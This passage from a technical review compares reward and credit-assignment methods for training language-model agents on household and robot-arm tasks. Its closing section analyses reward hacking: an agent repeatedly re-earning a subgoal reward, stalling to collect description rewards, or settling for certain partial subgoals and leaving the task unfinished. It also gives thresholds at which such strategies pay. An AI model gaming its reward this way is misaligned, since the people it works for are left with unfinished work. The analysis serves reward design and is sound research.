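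Without subgoal rewards, the agent learns nothing from the failed attempt, even if it picked up and washed the apple before running out of time. With a reward for completing one subgoal at turn 6, the first six turns each get between 0.90 and 1.00 in credit, and the later turns get none. The subgoal reward therefore separates the useful early turns from the aimless later ones, but it doesn't separate useful from wasted turns within the first six, so a detour at turn 3 still gets 0.94.

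Penalties spread backwards in the same way. If the action at turn 3 is invalid and gets a penalty of 0.5, its advantage falls from 0.94 to 0.44, and the advantages of the two turns before it fall by almost as much. The invalid action still has a positive advantage because the agent reached the subgoal three turns later.

Many PPO implementations also subtract the batch average from all advantages. The zeros in the table would then become negative, but the order would stay the same.

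### What a trained critic adds

With a trained critic, credit also depends on how the critic's prediction changes from turn to turn. The next table shows the last four turns of a successful attempt in which the only reward is a completion bonus of 4. The critic's predictions are invented for the example.

| Event | Prediction before the turn | Residual δ | Advantage, critic at zero | Advantage, trained critic |
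|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks up the apple | 2.0 | 0.57 | 3.77 | 1.84 |
| walks to the bathroom | 2.6 | −0.82 | 3.84 | 1.29 |
| walks to the open fridge | 1.8 | 1.17 | 3.92 | 2.15 |
| puts the apple in the fridge | 3.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The walk to the bathroom was a mistake, as its residual of −0.82 shows. Its advantage in this attempt is still 1.29, because with λ at 0.99 the advantage also includes the good turns that followed. Training corrects this only over many attempts. A prediction of 1.8 after the walk means that the agent goes on to finish about 45% of the time. When it fails from there, the walk gets an advantage of about −2.6, so the walk's average advantage is close to its residual.

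A trained critic also changes the advantages in failed episodes. If an agent was likely to succeed and then failed, its turns get negative advantages until the critic's prediction drops to zero, because the return is lower than predicted. Turns after that get advantages of about zero, because the prediction now matches the return.

A subgoal reward gives less credit to the action that earns it as the critic learns to predict the reward. Suppose the agent picks up the apple almost every time, so the critic predicts a return of 2.9 before the pick-up, including the subgoal reward of 1, and 2.0 after it. The residual is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 − 2.9 = 0.08, so the pick-up gets almost no further credit. If the agent fails to pick up the apple, the residual can be clearly negative.

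This makes subgoal rewards most useful while the critic is still poor. ERA's critic starts from the weights of the fine-tuned model and trains for three rounds before the policy changes, so it should do better than predicting zero. But it learns from few attempts, and even the critic that Gao and colleagues tested in ALFWorld often misranked pairs of actions. A reward for washing the apple doesn't depend on the critic's predictions, because the simulator checks whether the apple is clean.

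### Turns or tokens

A language model produces its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so standard PPO for language models calculates an advantage for each token. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes how to include rewards for individual turns in this calculation using GAE. Commonly, the last token of a response receives the turn's reward and all earlier tokens receive zero.

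Predicting a return after every token suits household tasks poorly. The house doesn't change while the model writes "I should check the counter", yet the critic has to make a new prediction after each token. In ERA's demonstrations with added reasoning, a household response averages about 160 tokens, so a 20-turn attempt requires about 3,200 predictions, compared with 20 if the critic made one per turn. Chen and colleagues argue that values for single tokens carry little meaning in these tasks and make training unstable.

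Another problem is that discounting shrinks the credit that early tokens get. If it multiplies the credit by 0.9801 at each token, the first token of a 160-token response gets only 4% of the credit that the last token gets, and earlier turns get hardly any. Designers can avoid this by setting γ and λ to 1 for tokens, but then the estimates depend more on chance events later in the attempt.

ERA treats the whole response as one action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, before the model starts to write, and all tokens in the response share one advantage. Turn-PPO, described in the credit assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), also treats each whole response as one action.

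*VAGEN* (2025) proposes a two-level compromise. It first calculates an advantage for each turn and places it on the last token of the response, then runs a second GAE calculation backwards through the other tokens. This assigns the turn's credit to the right response, but the critic still has to make predictions for individual tokens.

Chen and colleagues compared the three approaches on household tasks (EB-ALFRED) and robot-arm tasks (EB-Manipulation), using the same starting model and mixed reward.

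| Credit | EB-ALFRED, all | EB-ALFRED, seen kinds | EB-ALFRED, unseen kinds | EB-Manipulation, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| Per token | 58.8% | 66.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Two levels | 60.4% | 67.3% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| Per turn | 65.2% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 48.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved results on the robot-arm tasks by 8.3 percentage points with credit per turn, but not with credit per token. On unseen household tasks, the gains were 13 points with credit per turn and one point with credit per token. The three approaches were within three points of each other on the seen household tasks, so the choice mattered mostly for kinds of tasks that the agent had not trained on.

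The completion bonus alone did not improve ERA on unseen household tasks, even with per-turn credit, and the mixed reward barely improved it with per-token credit. In these experiments, the agent needed both the additional rewards and a method that assigned them to the right turns.

The evidence is still thin. The 6.4-point lead on EB-ALFRED is 16 of 250 tasks, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison. Two evaluations of that size can differ by four points or more by chance alone, and repeated training runs would add further variation. Chance is a less likely explanation because credit per turn did better on both benchmarks. But the comparison covers only one model, with three billion parameters, and the result may partly reflect how well the token-level settings suited long responses.

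Credit per turn also loses some information, because every token in a response gets the same blame even if the reasoning was sound and only the final action was wrong. *VETTA* (2026) uses the turn's advantage as the average for the response and lets token-level estimates move individual tokens above or below it. The critic's errors on single tokens then can't change the response's overall credit.

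### What GRPO does with subgoal rewards

Standard GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, based on the attempt's total reward. Subgoal rewards can change that total, but the advantage does not depend on when the agent earned them.

Suppose four attempts at the apple task earn these rewards:

| Attempt | Total reward | GRPO advantage for every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the apple and finishes | 5 | 1.69 |
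| Picks up the apple at turn 6, then wanders | 1 | −0.39 |
| Wanders, then picks up the apple at turn 25 | 1 | −0.39 |
| Never picks up the apple | 0 | −0.91 |

GRPO gives the second and third attempts the same advantage, although the agent found the apple much sooner in one of them. Within the second attempt, the six turns that led to the apple get the same −0.39 as the wandering afterwards. GAE with an untrained critic would have given those six turns an advantage of about 1 and the wandering 0. GRPO makes all of these turns less likely because another attempt in the group did better.

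The subgoal rewards still help GRPO rank attempts when none finishes the task, but training has to average over many groups to pick out the turns that led to the apple.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a version of GRPO for multi-turn tasks that counts each attempt's reward once per turn when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. If a success with reward 1 takes 10 turns and a failure with reward 0 takes 30, the mean reward is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The success gets an advantage of 1.73 and the failure −0.58, compared with 1 and −1 in ordinary GRPO. This changes how strongly each attempt counts, but it doesn't identify when in an attempt the progress happened.

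A method that compares attempts with each other can avoid the loss by also comparing the rewards that followed a particular turn. This can assign credit more precisely even when the only positive reward is the completion bonus.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use the fact that several attempts at one task often pass through the same situation. Their method, GiGPO, works in four steps:

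1. The agent makes eight attempts at the same task from the same starting state. Each attempt gets an episode advantage, as in GRPO.
2. A program searches all eight attempts for identical states, which Feng and colleagues call anchor states, and collects the actions that the agent took from each one.
3. For each of these actions, the program calculates the discounted return from that turn onwards. It subtracts the average for the same anchor state and, in one version, divides by the standard deviation. The result is the step advantage.
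4. The program adds the step advantage to the episode advantage, with equal weight.

Suppose the agent is at the sink three times across two attempts. In the first attempt, it walks to an empty cabinet at turn 4, goes back to the sink, walks to the counter with the apple at turn 6, and finishes the task at turn 12. In the second attempt, it leaves the sink for the bedroom and never finishes. With a completion bonus of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, as in the ALFWorld experiments, the discounted returns are 6.63 for the cabinet, 7.35 for the counter and 0 for the bedroom. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives step advantages of 0.60, 0.81 and −1.41.

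GiGPO has ranked the three choices correctly without a critic or subgoal rewards. Discounting gives the cabinet a lower value than the counter because the agent chose the cabinet earlier, when the bonus was further away. The difference is small, and the detour to the cabinet still gets a positive value because the attempt succeeded.

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for completing the task and −0.1 for an invalid action, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows results for the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation. GiGPO's additional calculations took about half a second per training round, and the rest of the round took about six minutes.

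| Training | 1.5B, all tasks | 1.5B, two-object tasks | 7B, all tasks | 7B, two-object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 47.4% | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 53.5% | 77.6% | 64.7% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 76.4% | 90.8% | 79.2% |

GiGPO beat GRPO by about 13 points with both models, and by more on tasks with two objects, which require more steps. Both methods used the same reward, so the gain came from how GiGPO distributed it. PPO's critic should also give finer credit, but it helps only as far as its predictions are accurate. PPO did much worse than GRPO with the smaller model and only slightly better with the larger one.

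The smaller model's results also show that an agent can learn from a completion bonus even if it completes only a few percent of tasks at the start. At a completion rate of 4.1%, about 72% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so only four or five of the 16 groups in each round would contain at least one. In the other groups, the penalties gave a small signal about invalid actions but no information about the task. The model still reached a completion rate of 72.8% with GRPO and 86.7% with GiGPO.

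GiGPO depends on finding identical states. These are easy to find in ALFWorld because the agent reads standard descriptions and keeps returning to the same places. *PGPO* (2026), which builds on the same kind of grouping, found that only 3.2% of actions in its ALFWorld training had no other action to compare with, and 81% were in groups of eight or more. Feng and colleagues also used GiGPO with a vision-language model on a box-pushing puzzle and a card game, but images in such games repeat exactly. A robot that stops a few centimetres further left gets a different camera image of the same sink. Where no state repeats, the step advantages are all zero and GiGPO works like GRPO.

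### When identical states are not equivalent

An agent can get the same observation after making different amounts of progress. In an ALFWorld example from *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), an agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands, but before one of the visits it had already found and moved a target object. The best next action differs between the two visits, so comparing the actions taken there can mislead the agent.

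He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, address this by also comparing the states that came before. Their method, HGPO, groups all actions taken from the same state, then forms smaller groups in which the previous state matches too, then the one before that, and so on. It calculates an advantage in each group and takes a weighted average. With two past states and the simplest increasing weights, the three levels get weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from loosest to strictest. The strictest groups give the fairest comparison, but He and colleagues found that they are rare and small, which makes their averages unreliable.

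Cheng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind GiGPO, address the credit that a detour gets from eventual success. Their method, GraphGPO, merges all eight attempts into a single map. Each state is a point, each action is an arrow to the next state, and a program finds the shortest known route from each state to the completed task. An action gets a reward of

$$R = r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s') + c}$$

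where *r* is the reward for success, *ω* is a number between 0 and 1, *d(s′)* is the distance from the next state *s′* to the goal, and *c* is the cost of the action, which is 1 in the experiments. GraphGPO then compares the actions that leave the same state, and adds the episode advantage as GiGPO does. With *r* at 10 and ω at 0.9, for example, an action that leads to a state three steps from the goal gets 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6. If no known route leads from a state to the goal, the method sets its distance to one more than the longest known distance.

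This can give credit to a useful turn in a failed attempt. If the agent picks up the apple and then gets lost, but another attempt reaches the same state with the apple and completes the task, the pick-up counts as a step towards the goal. The distance acts somewhat like the state score in potential-based shaping, except that the program calculates it from the attempts, so the designer doesn't have to specify it.

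On ALFWorld, however, GraphGPO improved only slightly on GiGPO. It completed 92.7% of tasks with the 1.5B model and 95.3% with the 7B model, compared with 90.9% and 94.3% for GiGPO in the same paper. These gaps are weak evidence of a difference because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of about one point. The gain was larger on the box-pushing puzzle, from 76.9% to 87.0%.

Cheng and colleagues improved GiGPO more by using new attempts to replace groups in which all attempts failed or all succeeded. With the 1.5B model, this raised GiGPO's completion rate from 90.9% to 96.4%. The replacement requires more simulation, but the gain suggests that groups with identical outcomes were a bigger obstacle in ALFWorld than GiGPO's remaining errors in assigning credit.

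Feng and colleagues found that GiGPO's performance dropped substantially on all tasks when they removed the episode advantage. Cheng and colleagues later found that GiGPO did just as well on ALFWorld without it (91.4% compared with 90.9%), though it did worse on the box-pushing puzzle. How well the step advantages work alone therefore seems to depend on the environment and the training setup.

GiGPO and GraphGPO can only redistribute rewards that the agent has already earned. If all eight attempts fail, GiGPO has no completion bonus to trace back and GraphGPO's map contains no route to the goal. A subgoal reward can still credit the turns that led to a clean apple. GiGPO can be combined with subgoal rewards because its step advantage counts only the rewards from a turn onwards, which preserves timing information that GRPO loses. Feng and colleagues note that GiGPO extends to such rewards,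 but they did not include them in their ALFWorld experiments.

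## How much do subgoal rewards raise the share of tasks completed?

In the most direct comparisons on household tasks, subgoal rewards raised the completion rate by between almost nothing and about 13 percentage points. ERA, the vision-language agent with three billion parameters, gained 3 points when Chen and colleagues added subgoal rewards to the completion bonus, and 14 when they also added penalties for invalid actions. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured gains in the text environment ALFWorld of 10 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.5 points for one with seven billion. Each figure comes from comparing single training runs, so part of each difference may be chance.

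### The ERA experiment

Before PPO, ERA's model trained on questions as well as recorded attempts. For the household tasks (EB-ALFRED), it trained first on about 48,000 questions about action sequences, such as which action was missing or how to order shuffled actions, and then on the 913 recorded attempts, with step-by-step reasoning added. For the robot-arm tasks (EB-Manipulation), it trained first on about 15,000 questions about the positions of objects and then on 622 recorded attempts.

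In EB-ALFRED, the agent has up to 30 turns and chooses actions such as "find an apple", "pick up" or "slice". As *RoboAgent* (2026) notes, "find" lets the agent approach any object in the environment, so it needs to search less than in ALFWorld. In EB-Manipulation, the agent has up to 15 turns to stack objects, sort shapes or wipe a table. Each action is seven numbers giving the position, rotation and grip of the robot's hand, and a motion planner moves the arm there.

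| Reward | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | +4 | +3 |
| Each new subgoal | +1 for meeting a condition of the task | +1 for first coming close to an object named in the instruction |
| Behaviour | −0.5 for an invalid action | +0.5 for an accurate description of the scene, −0.5 for a poor one |

The household subgoals are conditions in the task's PDDL description, such as the apple having been washed. The agent receives the reward for each subgoal only once, even if it washes the apple again. Invalid actions include picking up a second object while already holding one and opening a fridge that is already open. The robot arm has no penalty for invalid actions. Instead, a program compares the agent's written description of the scene with the true types and colours of the objects. The agent gains 0.5 if it gets more than 75% of the objects right and loses 0.5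 if it gets fewer than 25% right.

Chen and colleagues trained on three groups of tasks: basic ones, ones with long or distracting instructions, and ones that describe objects by their appearance. They held back two other groups, which require common sense or an understanding of spatial relations. "Unseen" refers to these two groups, not to new rooms, since all EB-ALFRED tasks take place in rooms that also appear in ALFRED's training data, according to *RoboAgent*.

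### What each reward added

Chen and colleagues trained four versions from the same fine-tuned model with the same settings. They published this comparison only for the unseen tasks. The first row shows the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward during PPO | EB-ALFRED | Change | EB-Manipulation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 47.0% | | 32.3% | |
| Completion bonus only | 46% | −1.0 | 41.7% | +9.4 |
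| Bonus and subgoals | 49% | +2.0 | 42.8% | +10.5 |
| Bonus and behaviour | 47% | 0.0 | 41.7% | +9.4 |
| All three | 60% | +13.0 | 43.8% | +11.5 |

On household tasks, the completion bonus alone added nothing, and subgoal rewards alone didn't help much. With both, the agent completed 14 more tasks out of 100 than with the bonus alone. Completion rose from 42% to 54% on unseen common-sense tasks and from 50% to 66% on unseen spatial tasks.

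The robot arm shows nearly the opposite pattern. The completion bonus alone accounted for 9.4 of the 11.5 points gained with the full mix. Subgoal and description rewards together added the other 2.1 points.

The value of subgoal rewards on household tasks therefore depends on the rest of the reward. They added 3 points to the completion rate without the penalties and 13 with them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to combining positive guidance with negative constraints. The combination may help because an agent that only faces penalties can avoid them with harmless actions that lead nowhere, while an agent that only earns subgoal rewards loses little by trying actions that fail. Counting the invalid actions and completed subgoals under each reward would test this explanation, but Chen and colleagues report only completion rates for the four versions.

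### How reliable the 14 points are

With 100 test tasks, a completion rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points if the runs are independent. The 14-point gain is therefore about two standard errors, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 3-point gain from subgoals alone is three tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of 3 points at the same threshold would take about 2,200 test tasks per version.

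The evidence that the two additions reinforce each other is weaker. Separately they raised the completion rate by 3 points and 1 point, and together they raised it by 14, which is 10 points more than the sum. But the 10-point difference is calculated from four measured completion rates, and its standard error is also about 10 points. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, since all four agents faced the same tasks, but Chen and colleagues report only totals.

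These calculations account for chance variation in the test but not in training. Two training runs with the same reward can end at different completion rates because the agent happens to try different actions. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, although one run took only about 12 hours on two GPUs.

Results from ALFWorld suggest how large this variation can be. *T2SPO* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO and one advantage per turn, as in ERA, with two seeds for each version. The 7B agent completed 90.2% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so its two runs ended about 13 points apart despite identical settings and rewards. The two 1.5B runs ended about 9 points apart. ERA's training was much shorter, which may have given runs less time to diverge, but its 14-point gain is only slightly larger than the gap between the 7B runs.

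*T2SPO* also tests an additional reward, based on an estimate of how many turns remain before the task is complete. The average completion rate stayed at 91.4% with the 1.5B model and rose from 90.2% to 91.4% with the 7B model. At each size, one seed improved and the other got worse, so a single seed could have shown either a gain or a loss. This reward is based on estimated progress instead of specific subgoals, and the agents had little room to improve.

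With ERA's full reward but a different method of assigning credit, the agent completed 48% or 50% of the unseen household tasks, depending on the method. Across the paper's two main comparisons, five variants of the training therefore ended between 46% and 50%, and only the complete method reached 60%. Its published scores are identical in both comparisons, so they evidently come from the same run. If that run was lucky, the benefits of both the mixed reward and the per-turn credit are smaller than they appear.

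The full mix may also have benefited from tuning. Chen and colleagues chose its values by trial and error, then removed parts of it for the comparison. They don't mention adjusting the values that remained. A completion bonus might have done better with settings chosen for it.

### Do longer tasks need more frequent rewards?

Chen and colleagues conclude that subgoal and behaviour rewards matter most for long tasks. The additional rewards helped far more on the household tasks, which allow twice as many turns as the robot-arm tasks. The shortest robot-arm tasks take only four or five steps, and Chen and colleagues suggest that PPO can more easily trace a completion bonus back to the right turns when a task is short.

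This is plausible, but the tasks differ less in length than in their turn limits. If each training sample from the recorded attempts is one turn, a household demonstration averages about 10 turns and a robot-arm demonstration about 7. With ERA's settings and an untrained critic, the first action in a 10-turn success gets 83% as much credit as the last, compared with 89% in a 7-turn success. Fading credit alone therefore can't explain why the bonus worked on one benchmark and did nothing on the other. Length may still matter in other ways, because the agent's own attempts are probably longer than the demonstrations and every further turn adds noise.

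The benchmarks also differ in many other respects:

| | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | 30 | 15 |
| Rounds of PPO | 15 | 50 |
| Parallel simulators per round | 50 | 48 |
| Part of the model that processes images | left unchanged | trained |
| Unseen tasks completed before PPO | 47.0% | 32.3% |
| Subgoals | conditions of the task | coming close to an object |

The number of rounds may matter most. Counted the same way, the household agent had about 750 attempts and the robot-arm agent had about 2,400. The completion bonus may have needed more than 15 rounds to improve the household agent. The subgoal rewards also differ. Washing an apple completes part of the task, whereas moving the gripper close to a block is only a first step towards grasping it, so the robot arm's subgoal rewards may have been less useful at any task length.

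A better test would compare short and long tasks within the same benchmark. EB-ALFRED has a suitable group of 50 long tasks, which typically take more than 15 steps according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026). ERA's published results cover only the other five groups, so they don't show whether subgoal rewards help more on longer tasks.

More frequent rewards do not guarantee that a policy will complete a long task. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot arm to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 15 moves in the right order. The policies completed 0% of attempts with either a sparse or a dense reward. These policies were not language models, and the tie doesn't show which reward was better.

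### Two methods without subgoal rewards

Chen and colleagues also compared ERA with their own reproductions of two earlier methods, RL4VLM and VAGEN, which train vision-language agents without rewards for intermediate steps. The reproductions started from the same fine-tuned model as ERA and used the same training settings. The table shows results averaged over the groups of tasks on each benchmark.

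| Training | EB-ALFRED, seen | EB-ALFRED, unseen | EB-Manipulation, seen | EB-Manipulation, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 62.0% | 47.0% | 45.1% | 32.3% |
| RL4VLM | 65.3% | 30.0% | 31.0% | 8.3% |
| VAGEN | 66.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 9.4% |
| ERA | 68.7% | 60.0% | 51.4% | 43.8% |

On household tasks, RL4VLM and VAGEN improved slightly on the kinds of tasks they were trained on, but RL4VLM lost 17 points and VAGEN lost 14 on the other kinds. At first sight, this suggests that an agent trained without subgoal rewards learns habits that don't transfer to other kinds of tasks.

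But ERA's run with only the completion bonus also lacked subgoal rewards, and it completed 46% of the unseen household tasks, so the lack of subgoal rewards alone can't explain a fall to 30% or 33%. The contrast is greater on the robot arm, where ERA improved by 9.4 points with the bonus alone while the other two methods lost more than 20 points.

How the methods assign credit is one likely cause. VAGEN uses the two-level method, but ERA with two-level credit and its full reward completed 50% of the unseen household tasks, compared with VAGEN's 33%. Some of that gap may come from the rewards, and some from other differences between the two systems. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train VAGEN with ERA's subgoal rewards and penalties and change nothing else.

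### Subgoal rewards in ALFWorld

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ERA, made the most informative comparison from 2026. They added subgoal rewards to GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. Their method, Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping (DARS), treats a task as a set of conditions, some of which depend on others. For example, washing the apple counts as progress only if the agent has the right object.

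After each attempt, a language model reads the record and marks the steps at which a condition became true, was broken or was repaired. A program then calculates a progress score:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i\, w_i$$

*M* is the number of conditions. *S* is 1 for a condition that currently holds and 0 for one that doesn't. The weight *w* is normally 1, but if the condition depends on one that the agent has broken, *w* falls to *e* to the power of −λ*d*, where *d* is the number of links to the nearest broken condition and λ sets how fast the weight falls as *d* grows. The reward for a step is the change in this score, usually limited to 0.3 in either direction before any scaling.

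Suppose a task has three conditions in a chain: the agent has the apple, the apple is clean, and the apple is in the fridge. After the agent meets the first two, the score is 0.67. If the agent then swaps the apple for a potato, the first condition breaks. With λ at 1, the weight of the second condition falls to 0.37 and the score falls to 0.12. The score changes by −0.54, so the agent gets the maximum penalty of −0.3. If it picks the clean apple up again, the score returns to 0.67 and the agent gets a reward of 0.3.

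The subgoal rewards replace the completion reward when GiGPO compares actions from the same state. The comparison of whole attempts still depends on whether the agent completed the task, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions. An agent that reaches several subgoals and then fails can therefore get credit for particular steps, but reaching them doesn't rank its whole attempt above other failed ones.

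| Training for 500 steps | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| GiGPO with DARS | 96.9% | 98.6% |

The 7B agent already completed nearly every task without subgoal rewards, so its small gain is weak evidence about whether larger models need them. The 1.5B agent had more room to improve. In paired test episodes, the 1.5B agent picked up the wrong object once, while the GiGPO agent did so ten times.

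The 10-point gain is closer to ERA's result than it appears from the headline numbers. Both GiGPO runs already included a small penalty for invalid actions, so the closest match in ERA is the step from bonus and penalties to the full mix, which raised the completion rate by 13 points. Two quite different agents therefore gained similar amounts when subgoal rewards were added to existing penalties.

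The ALFWorld result has the same weakness as ERA's, because each figure comes from one training run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the trained agents several times, but they point out that this doesn't measure the variation between training runs. The GiGPO baseline reached its best result at step 200 and stayed below it afterwards, while the DARS agent kept improving after step 300, so part of the final gap comes from the baseline's decline.

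The benefit also depended on how DARS calculated the rewards. With λ at 0, a broken condition loses its own credit but the conditions that depend on it keep theirs, so the reward is close to a simple count of subgoals. This version completed 86.0% of tasks with the 1.5B model and 95.2% with the 7B model, compared with 92.0% and 98.6% for the standard version in the same test. It did no better than GiGPO without subgoal rewards, but these results don't all come from the same runs, since the standard version's score with the 1.5B model was 92.0% here instead of 96.9%.

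A separate test after 150 steps gave a more favourable result for simple counting:

| Treatment of progress that depends on a broken condition | Completion rate, 1.5B |
|---|---|
| Keeps full credit (λ = 0) | 90.2% |
| Loses some credit (λ = 0.5) | 94.3% |
| Loses more credit (λ = 1) | 91.4% |
| Loses all credit | 84.2% |

A moderate reduction worked best and removing all credit worked worst, but differences of a few points could again come from variation between training runs. In the first test, switching λ between 0 and 1 changed the rewards in only 2% to 12% of cases, a small change to explain a 6-point difference.

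Cheng and colleagues also brought a 1.5B model to about this level without subgoal rewards, by replacing groups of attempts whose outcomes were identical. DARS uses some of the same groups, because it can still distinguish useful steps from useless ones when every attempt fails. No experiment has yet combined the two methods to test whether their gains add together.

### Faster learning or a higher final rate?

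Subgoal rewards may help an agent learn faster without making it better in the end, in which case a short experiment shows a large benefit and a longer one shows little. Chen, Zhang and colleagues saw this with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Their 1.5B agent with subgoal rewards led by five points after 150 steps, but the agent without them had caught up by step 200. Subgoal rewards can also increase partial completion without raising the completion rate. In a run with a 7B model, DARS raised the score for meeting the customer's requirements by 2.1 points but did not clearly increase completed purchases.

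Robot-arm experiments show a similar pattern. *WoVR* (2026) compares a reward for success with a denser reward from a vision-language model that estimates progress. The agent trained with the denser reward improved faster early in training, but both agents ended at a similar level. Collecting attempts also took about three times as long with the denser reward, because the model that calculated it was much larger.

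*AtomicRL* (2026) reports that, with its training method, rewarding completed subtasks worked better than rewarding progress more frequently. Dense rewards helped most while the robot rarely succeeded. Later, they could lead the robot to pursue small local gains and weaken the influence of the completion reward. *AtomicRL* therefore gradually reduces the additional reward during training.

The best reward frequency also seems to depend on the training algorithm. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three frequencies in TextWorld, the text-game system on which ALFWorld is built. It uses a 7B model, 3,000 episodes, and two algorithms, PPO and RLOO. RLOO, like GRPO, compares attempts with one another. The model scored 0.29 before training.

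| Average steps per reward | Score with PPO | Score with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (completion only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

With PPO, the middle frequency of subgoal rewards removed all of the gain from the completion reward, while the highest frequency gave the best result. With RLOO, the two denser versions did equally well. Results from one algorithm and one set of subgoals therefore do not reliably predict how another agent will respond.

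ERA's training stopped after 15 rounds, early enough that faster learning alone could explain the 14-point gap on household tasks. A longer run would show whether the agent trained only with completion bonuses eventually catches up. In ALFWorld, the 1.5B agent with subgoal rewards was still ahead after 500 steps, which is some evidence that the benefit lasts, at least for a small model that hasn't yet mastered the tasks.

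## When does it pay an agent to collect subgoal rewards and leave the task unfinished?

An agent can get more reward by leaving a task unfinished if it can collect the same subgoal reward repeatedly, if trying to finish would risk rewards it could otherwise be certain of getting, or if it expects the penalties for the last steps to outweigh the value of its chance at the completion bonus. In these cases, training can make the agent better at collecting rewards but worse at finishing the task.

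Two published formulas show how easily an agent can earn more reward by collecting subgoal rewards and leaving the task unfinished. ERA's reward for household tasks gives the agent 4 for completing the task, 1 for each subgoal and −0.5 for an invalid action. LLaRP's gives 10 for completion, 5 for each subgoal and −0.1 for an invalid action, and subtracts 0.01 every turn. Discounting changes the results only slightly, so most of the calculations leave it out.

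### Earning the same reward again

Suppose that holding the apple is a subgoal and that the agent gets ERA's reward of 1 every time it picks the apple up. By repeatedly picking it up and putting it down, the agent earns a reward every second turn, or 15 over a 30-turn episode. Finishing a task with two subgoals earns 6 and ends the episode. The agent passes 6 with its seventh pick-up, less than halfway through the episode. With LLaRP's values, an agent that opened and closed the fridge for 32 turns would earn about 80, compared with about 20 for finishing the task.

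The agent earns the most reward by repeating the subgoal until it has just enough turns left to finish the task, then finishing it and collecting the completion bonus. Its completion rate could be high even though it wastes most of each episode, and one mistake near the end would leave the task unfinished.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by rewarding each subgoal only the first time the agent reaches it. For the robot arm, a program keeps a list of the objects that matter for the task and marks each one when the gripper first comes close to it. Approaching a marked object again earns no further reward.

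It is less clear whether LLaRP's agent can earn its 5 points twice for the same subgoal. Szot and colleagues write only that they reward the agent for reaching any of the planner's subgoals, and the README of *ml-llarp*, their code, doesn't describe the reward. Their results suggest that each subgoal counts once. After 200 million steps of training, the agent needed fewer than six turns on average for its training tasks, even with every failure counted as 32 turns. This figure follows from an efficiency score they measured for one training run. If opening the fridge again had earned another 5 points, the agent would probably have learned this during training and taken more turns.

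ERA's robot-arm reward gives the agent 0.5 in every turn in which it describes more than 75% of the objects correctly, so accurate descriptions could earn 7.5 over 15 turns. The completion bonus is only 3. Unless the code caps the description rewards, an agent that describes the scene well and finishes at turn 5 earns 5.5 in total, 2 points less than one that describes it equally well for 15 turns and never finishes. Subgoal rewards don't change the comparison, because both agents can collect them. By this count, an agent earns more by finishing than by continuing for all 15 turns only if it finishes after turn 9.

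The results show no sign that the arm learned to stall. Adding the description reward to the bonus did not change its completion rate on unseen tasks. Perhaps its descriptions were not accurate enough to make stalling worthwhile. If they earned 0.2 points per turn on average, another 10 turns of describing would add 2 points, less than the bonus.

### A certain part or an uncertain whole

Rewarding each subgoal only once doesn't help if the agent has to choose between completing some of the subgoals and attempting the whole task. Suppose an agent has to wash an apple and a pear and put them in a box, which it must find and bring to the table. The subgoals are the clean apple, the clean pear and the box on the table. The agent is certain to succeed if it washes the fruit first, but then it has no time left to find the box. If it looks for the box first, it finishes the task with probability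 *p* and otherwise runs out of time without completing any subgoal.

Let *K* be the number of subgoals, *r* the reward for each, *S* the completion bonus and *k* the number of subgoals that the agent can reach for certain. The safe plan earns *kr*. The risky plan earns *Kr* + *S* with probability *p*, so its expected reward is *p*(*Kr* + *S*). The safe plan is therefore better whenever

$$p < \frac{kr}{Kr + S} = \frac{k}{K + S/r}$$

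The second form shows that only the ratio of the bonus to the subgoal reward matters. This ratio is 4 in ERA and 2 in LLaRP, so the safe plan is better in more cases with LLaRP's values.

| Subgoals certain | Subgoals in the task | Threshold with ERA's values | Threshold with LLaRP's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 29% | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | 38% | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 50% | 63% |

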